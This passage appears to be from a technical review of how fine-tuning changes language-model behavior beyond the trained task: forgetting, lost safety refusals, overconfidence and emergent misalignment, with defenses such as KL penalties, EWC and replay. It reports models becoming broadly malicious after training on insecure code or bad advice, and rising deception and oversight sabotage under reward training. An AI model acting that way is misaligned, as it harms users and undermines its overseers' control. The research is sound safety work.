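Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning mainly in that it trains on the current model's own answers (on-policy data) and also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task and found that on-policy data explained why reinforcement learning forgot less. A method that imitates only the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from right and wrong answers written by other models, forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

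Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Without the KL penalty, the trade-off between learning and forgetting was about the same, except in Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE also forgot little, but they often learned less too, so this result is weaker evidence.

One of their results seems to contradict the oracle experiment. In their Self-SFT method, the original model answers each prompt five times and then trains on its correct answers. Like the oracle labels, these answers come from the original model's own distribution with the wrong ones removed. Yet Self-SFT caused severe forgetting, including the 34.6-point loss described above.

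Sample size probably explains the difference. ParityMNIST has only ten possible outputs, but a written solution can take an enormous number of forms. A model minimizes its loss on five particular solutions by reproducing only those five, which moves it far from the distribution they came from. Fresh samples remove this effect. The average of ∇log π over a model's own answers is zero, so wording unrelated to correctness is as likely to lose probability as to gain it.

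The samples do not have to be completely fresh. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers only at the start of each pass over the data, supervised fine-tuning matched the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers and caused little or no forgetting. Lowering the learning rate of Self-SFT also reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy, even after more passes.

### Forward and reverse KL

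Another explanation concerns the direction of the KL divergence. Let π* be the target distribution and π the model's distribution. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward divergence, KL(π*‖π), which is large if the model gives very low probability to outputs that are likely under the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π*), which is large if the model gives high probability to outputs that are very unlikely under the target. Reverse KL penalizes missing parts of the target less, so one might expect minimizing it to cause more forgetting.

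Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves. The target had an old peak, representing existing abilities, and a new one. When the model was a single bell curve that started at the old peak, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. By the time the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. When the model had a second, spare peak, reverse KL moved it to the new peak and left the old one nearly intact, while forward KL shifted probability away from the old peak, reducing the overlap there by 0.12. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the spare peak started farther from the new peak.

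Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyze this model mathematically. The simplest case is one in which the old and new behaviors never produce the same output. Let s be the probability that the model gives to the old behavior, and a the probability that it should keep. If both behaviors are already correct and only s can change, the two objectives are

$$\text{forward, new data only: } \log\frac{1}{1-s},\qquad \text{reverse, full target: } s\log\frac{s}{a}+(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-a}.$$

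The first is smallest at s = 0, so training on new data alone eventually eliminates the old behavior, even though the model represents it perfectly. The second is smallest at s = a. When the behaviors overlap, reverse KL can also distort the old behavior, but for bell curves this distortion shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between them.

The comparison changes two things at once, as Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. The forward objective sees only new data, while the reverse objective has a target that includes the old behavior. With the full target, the forward objective becomes

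$$a\log\frac{a}{s}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-s},$$

which is also smallest at s = a. Here, what decides whether the old behavior survives is whether the target contains it, and the direction of the divergence doesn't matter. Mixing a fraction of old examples into supervised training has this effect, since the optimal s then equals that fraction.

The model also has no prompts, so its old and new behaviors compete for probability on the same input. But a language model usually forgets old behaviors on prompts that differ from the training prompts. A penalty that covers only the training prompts does not include the old behavior in the target for those other prompts.

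### How copying a style can cause wrong answers

Liang and colleagues study how a model that imitates only correct answers could start to give wrong ones. Their linear model can answer a yes-or-no question in several wordings and always picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the examples always use "Yes" when the answer is yes, but use "No" and "Nope" equally often when it is no. On an old prompt whose correct answer is no, the model may then give 45 percent to "Yes" and 27.5 percent to each negative wording. It wrongly answers "Yes", even though the two negative wordings together have 55 percent.

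This can affect old tasks because supervised fine-tuning ties the preferred wording to whatever features the new prompts share. Let M be the number of wordings for each answer, ρ the share of a given wording in the examples, μ the average new prompt and η the step size. For a model without preferences among wordings, the first step changes the weights of that wording, apart from the part that tells yes from no, by an average of

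$$\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\rho-\frac1M\Big)\mu.$$

An old prompt that resembles μ therefore also raises the score of the preferred wording. Under exact policy gradients, equally rewarded wordings with equal weights receive the same update, so no preference develops. Liang and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning can then cause errors on a task the model had mastered, while reinforcement learning causes none.

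The result requires a starting model with no preference among wordings. If the model already favors one wording, ordinary policy-gradient training can make that wording still more common, as the previous section showed. The gap is also temporary, because supervised fine-tuning eventually corrects the errors if it continues with small enough steps. In simulations of eight tasks in a row with limited data, both methods made errors, but reinforcement learning forgot less at every learning rate. The study did not test language models.

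### Attention heads before and after training

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the parts of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct that survive fine-tuning on science questions. They searched for a circuit, meaning a set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) sufficient to reproduce the model's answers to chemistry questions. Before fine-tuning, the circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads. The circuit found after supervised fine-tuning included about 52 percent of those 297 heads, and the one found after reinforcement learning included about 68 percent.

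Chance accounts for much of this overlap. A random set of heads the size of the supervised model's circuit, about 265, would contain 46 percent of the base circuit, and one the size of the reinforcement-learning model's circuit, 296, would contain 51 percent. The difference between the methods is still visible, but measuring how much the circuits vary by accident would require a second search on the unchanged base model.

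The study also applied reinforcement learning to the supervised model rather than the base model, so it did not compare the two methods from the same starting point. If the measurements are right, reinforcement learning restored some of the original circuit. The resulting model forgot less than the supervised model, but its outputs diverged more from the base model's. This doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because they measured divergence on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old tasks.

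### When reinforcement learning forgets

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that catastrophic forgetting occurs under standard reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning. They trained models that process both images and text on five tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the base model did poorly and assigned low probability to the correct answers. They argue that earlier tests understated forgetting. One of those tests used datasets that were two to seven years older than the model, so pretraining may have already covered similar material.

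GRPO's KL penalty did not reduce forgetting in their experiments, and it slowed learning. They attribute this to the prompts on which it applies. A small divergence on old prompts does guarantee that old abilities survive. If rewards on an old task range from 0 to 1 and answers have H tokens, the change in average reward is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on old prompts, measured along the old model's answers. The guarantee is weak for long answers. With 500 tokens, a divergence of 0.001 per token still allows a loss of 50 percentage points. It is also only an upper limit, so a model can diverge a lot on old prompts and forget little, as in the circuit study.

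On-policy data does not guarantee retention either. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the model learns from a copy of itself that also sees feedback on the model's answer. The model is trained to match this teacher's probabilities for each token of the answer. Training covered mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. With a fixed teacher, the mathematics score rose from 32.7 to 56.4 percent after the first stage but was back at 34.4 percent at the end. The tool-use score was 48.9 percent before any training and 9.9 percent at the end. With a teacher that changed along with the model, the model's scores collapsed to near zero after the third stage.

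The model trained with GRPO learned mathematics more slowly, reaching 44.7 percent, but finished the sequence above the base model in every category. In single-task training, its largest loss on another benchmark was 4.3 points, on logic puzzles after training on tool use.

SDPO trains on the model's own answers, as GRPO does, but its teacher's probabilities favor particular wordings and formats as well as correct results. Wang and colleagues suggest that training can amplify these preferences, especially when the teacher copies them back from the student. The largest losses were on tasks moderately similar to the training task, while closely related and very distant benchmarks mostly improved. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell after SDPO training on each of the four tasks, including science.

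## Refusals, calibration and character after training on something else

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, admit ignorance and behave like a helpful assistant. Later training on a different task can change these behaviors, as well as abilities such as arithmetic. In several of the cases below, the new data or reward favored the change, even though it seemed not to address the behavior.

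### Refusals after training on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets of ordinary requests with helpful answers. Alpaca and Dolly contain only text, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. Each model went through the data once. The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5:

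| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt. In further runs on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the models more harmful, but more passes over the data did not always do so.

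Almost none of this training data concerns harmful requests, so one might call the answers to them unmentioned. But nearly every example shows a model complying with a request, which trains the model not to refuse. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal are a + bh, where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The model starts with a = −2 and b = 6. Harmless examples have h = 0, so the gradient for b is zero and only a changes:

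| a | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 98% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 73% |
| −8 | 0.03% | 12% |

The weight that detects harm is intact in every row, but refusals of harmful requests disappear because they also depend on a. The loss keeps falling slightly as a falls, so no finite value of a is optimal. The data in this example contains no harmful requests, but it does train against refusing.

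Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations, forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless, and the example illustrates the second. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism in real models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists earlier explanations based on a few outlier examples, aggressive training settings and the curvature of the loss. It argues instead that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that routes harmful requests to a refusal. This would also explain why the lost refusals are easy to recover.

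The finding is widely accepted. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) states that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety, but it cites studies from 2023 to 2025 for this. The rates in the first table are for models from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how much a model from 2026 would change.

### Why rewards for correct answers favor overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 60 percent should be correct 60 percent of the time. Pretraining encourages this. Suppose that two answers to a question seem plausible, and that the first is correct in 60 percent of such cases. If the model gives the first answer probability p, its average loss is

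$$-0.6\log p-0.4\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at p = 0.6.

In preference training, a reward model takes the place of this loss. If it gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, the expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. This is linear in p, so without a KL penalty the optimum is at the corner p = 1. With a penalty, the optimal odds of the first answer are

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\,e^{0.2/\beta}.$$

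The model gives the first answer a probability of 69 percent when β = 0.5 and 92 percent when β = 0.1. That answer is still correct in only 60 percent of cases, so the model has become overconfident.

The reward therefore bears on calibration here, because it depends on the same probabilities that calibration concerns and is highest when the model always gives the likelier answer. If the reward model also scores confident wording higher, as in the earlier example, the model's wording can become overconfident too.

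### Saying "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning on mathematics can make a model less likely to answer "I don't know" when it can't solve a problem. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on about 40,000 competition problems. They then tested the models on word problems that lack information needed to solve them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" to 30 percent of these before training and 8 percent afterward. The other three models did so for 0 or 1 percent after training.

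All the training problems had solutions. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so a guess with any chance of being right had a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. The reward therefore directly discouraged that response on solvable problems, and "I don't know" became less common on unsolvable problems as a side effect.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unsolvable versions for which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. Each cell in the table gives the result with standard training and then with this mixture. The first two columns show how often the models said "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, and the last column shows accuracy on solvable problems from the American Mathematics Competitions.

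| Model | Mathematics | Factual questions | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model needed a mixture with 30 percent unsolvable problems before it reliably declined to answer them. On the other four sets of solvable problems, accuracy fell by at most five percentage points.

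The new reward should lower accuracy somewhat. Suppose a model cannot tell which tenth of the problems are unsolvable, and it solves a solvable one with probability c. Saying "I don't know" earns 0.1 on average, and trying earns 0.9c. Giving up is better when c is below 1/9, so the optimal model also gives up on very hard problems that have a solution.

The models improved on factual questions even though the added examples were all mathematical. However, all five sets of answerable test questions were mathematical too, so they could not show whether the models had also started to decline factual questions they could have answered.

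*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this more broadly, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as those with a false premise or a missing necessary detail. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the chat models they were made from. The reasoning models declined to answer 24 percent less often on average, although they were more accurate on answerable questions. A language model judged whether each response counted as declining and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

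Both reasoning models learned mainly by imitating another model's written reasoning, so this comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning. Another test in the paper comes closer, using versions of Tülu 3 that its developers released from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly made the model better at recognizing unanswerable questions, except those that lacked necessary context. The next stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and instructions whose answers a program can check, made it worse at this.

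The models retain some ability to recognize such questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning text but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. A system prompt describing when to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, with little increase in unnecessary refusals. Training therefore seems to have mainly changed the default response, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

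### Mixed languages in reasoning text

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. A program rewarded correct answers and the required format, whatever language the model reasoned in. The model often mixed languages within one response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes this mixing to the pretrained model, whose training data was in several languages, especially English and Chinese.

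Language switching may be the clearest case of an unmentioned behavior, but training might not have changed it much. Suppose the pretrained model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching languages at each word. A 500-word answer then contains a switch about 5 percent of the time, and a 10,000-word answer about 63 percent of the time. If reward training makes the reasoning longer, mixed answers become common even though the chance per word stays the same. To find out whether training also raised that chance, one would have to compare the pretrained and reward-trained models on texts of the same length.

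DeepSeek changed two things for its next model, DeepSeek-R1. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of these came from R1-Zero itself, after filtering and correction by people. DeepSeek also added a reward for staying in one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's finding that this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance".

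If the language made no difference to correctness, some optimal model would use one language throughout and be just as accurate. The drop in performance could mean that switching languages sometimes helps the model reach the right answer, or only that training on two rewards at once is harder than training on one.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the data as 6,000 ordinary programming requests with answers that contain security flaws. The answers don't acknowledge the flaws or state a harmful intention.

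Betley and colleagues then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 fixed in advance. Drake and Eberstadt add that the rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7 percent for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

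Two controls show that programming practice alone does not cause the effect. Training on secure code did not produce it. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user explained that it was for teaching or legitimate research. Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

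Several groups have since found the effect with other training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the corresponding correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of unrelated prompts, respectively. These rates are not comparable with Betley and colleagues' because the questions differ.

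Reinforcement learning can also cause the effect. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect that training draws on something already present in the model. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, but safety training made no such difference in supervised fine-tuning. It may matter more in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own answers.

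The effect is less reliable under more realistic conditions. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on real programming tasks where it could cheat, it did not become broadly misaligned, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased. In Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the control with educational requests failed, because training on it led to misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for insecure code. Nadaf used the same eight questions as Betley and colleagues, but the effect of insecure code is weak in the Qwen model, which is much smaller than GPT-4o.

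### What the training data implies about its author

The insecure-code data contains no answers to questions about politics or personal wishes, but such answers may still be correlated with the training examples. A language model learns from text by many kinds of authors, and authors who give harmful answers on one subject probably do so on others. One explanation, which Nadaf calls the inference account, is that the model uses the examples as evidence about who is writing.

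Bayes' rule shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model initially gives a 1 percent probability to the author being reckless, and a reckless author is 20 times as likely as a careful one to write a given insecure answer. One such example raises the probability of a reckless author to 17 percent, two to 80 percent, and three to 99 percent. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, both authors are equally likely to provide it, so the examples don't change the probability. Real fine-tuning has a much weaker effect, since 6,000 examples made GPT-4o misaligned in only a minority of its answers.

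Some of Nadaf's other results support this account. He had the unmodified model read the same text under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. The differences in its internal activations pointed in similar directions for code, sports and two other subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more misalignment than the separate effects combined would predict, as expected if each subject gave the model further evidence about the data's author.

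The removal experiment also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so it can't show that a model could learn the narrow behavior without the broad one.

Wang and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-4o. They searched the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder for those that had become more active after training on wrong answers. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, controlled misalignment especially strongly. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. After reward training, o3-mini's written reasoning also sometimes mentioned characters such as a "bad boy persona".

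*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes instead that fine-tuning wears away the earlier alignment training. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained base model, the chat model, and the chat model after training on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code model assigned similar, fairly high probabilities to a violent wish, while the chat model assigned it a much lower one.

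Giordani also compared the gradients from insecure code with those from the same code after an educational request. They often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, which he takes as a sign that the two kinds of training push the model in different directions. But he first subtracted a mean from the gradients. If that mean was taken over both datasets and they were equally large, their average gradients would be exactly opposite after the subtraction, however similar they were before. Nadaf measured how much the first training step on each dataset would favor misaligned answers on various prompts. The results for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99, and the difference between them was only about 7 percent as large as the part they shared.

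Drake and Eberstadt tested both explanations on Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned the chat model on secure or insecure code, training either all the weights or only a low-rank adapter (LoRA). They then compared the resulting changes in the model's activations with two directions, one from the base model to the chat model and the other from aligned to misaligned answers. All four fine-tuned models had moved back toward the base model by about the same amount, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80. Only the model trained on insecure code with an adapter moved toward misaligned answers, and only that model became noticeably misaligned. Wearing away alignment therefore does not seem to be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues' result for GPT-4o is consistent with this, because a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

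The same measurements are relevant to the loss of refusals. Training on good code also moved the chat model toward its unaligned base model, without making it malicious.

### Broad and narrow solutions to the same training data

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or by learning to give bad advice in general. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution has the lower loss. If that were still true after unlimited training, the two solutions would not be equally optimal, and the objective alone would favor the broad one. But real training changes the weights only a little, so it also matters how much each solution can lower the loss with a small change.

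Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is 3g + m on medical prompts and 3g on all others. The weight g acts through a feature that pretraining has already built, so a small change has a large effect. The weight m is specific to medicine. Both start at zero, and training requires a tendency of 1 on medical prompts:

| Solution | g | m | Size of the change | Tendency on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
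| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Broad | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.9 |

All three solutions fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent ends at the nearest one, which is almost entirely broad. If a penalty or a short training run limits the size of the weight change to 0.2, the narrow approach reaches a tendency of 0.2, with a squared-error loss of 0.32, and the broad approach reaches 0.6, with a loss of 0.08. The broad approach therefore has the lower loss when the change is limited, although neither has an advantage when the weights can change freely.

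Nadaf found that the loss curved about seven times as much along the persona directions in the weights as along random ones, so small movements along the persona directions have large effects. This is consistent with a feature like g, since the training loss in the example curves nine times as much along g as along m.

The strongest evidence that the method can decide between the two solutions comes from Drake and Eberstadt. They trained Qwen2.5-32B's chat model on insecure code in two ways. With a low-rank adapter, 3.4 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With full fine-tuning, the rate was 0.3 percent, which was not clearly different from training on secure code. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes did not make full fine-tuning produce the broad effect. Among adapters, those with a higher rank caused less misalignment:

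| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The second column matters because the trained models often replied to ordinary questions with code, which does not count as misaligned. The decline in that column shows that these replies do not explain the trend. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter is too constrained to form a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it strengthens the existing persona instead.

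A preference for small weight changes can't be the whole explanation, at least for insecure code. On the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of the model, insecure code had little effect at any rank. Drake and Eberstadt also ran full fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, and they conclude that the rank of the update matters here, not its size.

Bad medical advice gave a different result from insecure code. Even full fine-tuning made about 22 percent of the 32-billion-weight model's answers misaligned, although it allowed just as much freedom to find a narrow solution. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to openly harmful advice being closer to what a malicious persona would say than insecure code, which looks like ordinary code.

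Drake and Eberstadt also tried steering the model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which raised the misalignment rate from about 24 to 50 percent. Nadaf, by contrast, prevented misalignment completely by removing several persona directions while training an adapter. Drake and Eberstadt pushed against only one direction while all the weights could change, and that freedom may have let the model reach a broad solution in another way.

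## Ways to hold unmentioned behavior in place

When a linear program has several optimal solutions, a modeler can choose among them by optimizing a second objective. Methods for preserving unmentioned behavior during fine-tuning also add a selection rule, but usually as a weighted penalty or a change to the data, so they can reduce performance on the new task. These methods differ in what they hold in place and on which inputs.

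### Penalties on weight changes

The simplest method penalizes distance from the initial weights w₀. L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", adds (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the loss. In a linear model with a small λ, the optimum is the perfect fit nearest w₀. Gradient descent reaches this fit even without the penalty, and Adam also reaches it if run to convergence with the penalty. L2-SP uses no old data, so it treats all weights alike, even though some affect old behavior much more than others.

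Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each weight its own penalty:

$$L(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_{0,i})^2,\qquad F_i=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial w_i}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The Fisher information $F_i$ measures how strongly weight $i$ affects the model's predictions on old data. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the penalty from Bayes' rule. It uses what the old data imply about the weights as the prior for the new task, and approximates that prior with a bell curve centered on the old weights. The full formula uses a matrix that also includes how weights act together, but developers often keep only its diagonal, as above.

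The earlier two-weight model, whose log-odds of answer A on a prompt (a, b) are aw₁ + bw₂, shows the difference. Both weights start at zero, and the new task requires log-odds of 2 on the prompt (1, 1). Suppose the old data contain a single prompt, on which A should stay at 50 percent. With a weak penalty, the probability of A on that prompt becomes:

| Penalty | Old prompt (1, 0) | Old prompt (2, −1) |
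|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | 73% | 73% |
| EWC, diagonal only | 50% | 31% |
| EWC, full matrix | 50% | 50% |

Only w₁ affects the output on the prompt (1, 0), so EWC leaves w₁ alone and changes w₂. On the prompt (2, −1), the effects of the two weights can cancel, but the diagonal version of EWC doesn't account for this and moves w₂ too far.

EWC did not help in a test on a recent model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Implicit*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which processes images and text, on eight tasks in a row. After the eighth task, scores on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 10.5 points with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 12.3 points with EWC. After the seventh, the loss had been slightly smaller with EWC, at 36.4 points compared with 39.4.

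### Low-rank adapters and weight averaging

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) restricts the rank of weight changes. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. But this limit doesn't depend on how the changes affect the model's behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that LoRA training can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless, and in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, lower ranks caused more misalignment. LoRA's practical advantage is that it leaves the original weights intact, so removing the adapter restores the old model exactly.

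Weight averaging mixes the weights from before and after training, w = (1 − a)w₀ + aw₁, and needs no data. In a linear model, a = 1/2 halves every change, both wanted and unwanted. Accuracy can still improve, because it depends only on which answer is most likely. Suppose training raises the log-odds of the correct answer from −1 to 3 on a new prompt and lowers them from 2 to −1 on an old one. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the averaged model gets both right. In a neural network, this reasoning holds only if the weights moved so little that the outputs change almost linearly between the two models. In the model that multiplies two weights, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but their average, (0, 0), outputs 0.

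### Old data and old outputs

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so it protects the behavior those examples show. A related method trains the new model to match the old model's outputs on general text, so it needs no correct answers. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) used this method while teaching models a made-up verb. Each update included a KL penalty for differences between the new model's predictions and the original's on 100 sentences, drawn from a set of 10,000 from Wikipedia and books. In the two-weight model, applying either method to the prompt (1, 0) gives the same result as EWC.

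Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several safeguards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using rank-32 adapters throughout. The models trained on subtly bad code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. A separate test taught them arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings. The KL penalty applied only to the training data. LDIFS, another penalty, limits changes in the model's internal activations on the same data. The first two columns are averages over the four harmful datasets:

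| Safeguard | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Misaligned answers on the trained subject | Correct answers in altered arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| 5% random harmless examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

The KL penalty greatly reduced misalignment on prompts it didn't cover, but partly by preventing the model from learning. The model learned about half as much of the narrow behavior with the penalty as without it, and almost none of the altered arithmetic. The penalty did not hinder learning on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6 percent with it and 41.6 percent without it. Each of these results comes from a single run.

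The selected examples worked best overall. Kaczér and colleagues found them by looking for answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and then removing refusals. The misaligned models were trained on subjects other than the one being tested, so the method does not require knowing which harmful data will appear, though it does require knowing what kind of misalignment to prevent.

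### Correctness-conditioned KL

An ordinary KL penalty also holds wrong answers in place. Let q be the reference model's probability of a correct answer and Z the trained model's. The forward divergence then splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(q)\|\mathrm{Bern}(Z)\big)+q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}^+\|\pi^+)+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}^-\|\pi^-).$$

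The first part compares only the two models' chances of being correct. The others compare the distributions within the correct answers (+) and within the wrong ones (−). Correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), which *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes, penalizes only KL(π_ref⁺‖π⁺). In the earlier example, where the reference model gives a wrong answer 50 percent of the time, A 30 percent and B 20 percent, the two penalties are:

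| Trained model | Wrong | A | B | Full KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, same odds | 10% | 54% | 36% | 0.51 | 0 |
| More accurate, favors A | 10% | 81% | 9% | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Less accurate, same odds | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0.51 | 0 |

When the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, the optimum under CoKL is therefore always correct and keeps the original odds between A and B, whatever the penalty's weight. However, the last row shows that exact CoKL would allow the model to lose almost all its accuracy on old prompts that no longer earn a reward.

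The version used in training is less permissive. Its loss has one term that makes the reference model's correct answers more likely and another that makes the current model's correct answers less likely, so on average accuracy is free to change. But if the current model gives no correct answers in a group of samples, only the first term remains, and it pushes the model back toward correct answers.

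The table repeats the earlier results for standard KL in mathematics training followed by chat training, and adds chat scores and three alternatives. As before, a mathematics score of 100 means no forgetting, and 0 means as much forgetting as without a penalty. A chat score of 0 matches performance before chat training, and 100 matches performance after chat training without a penalty.

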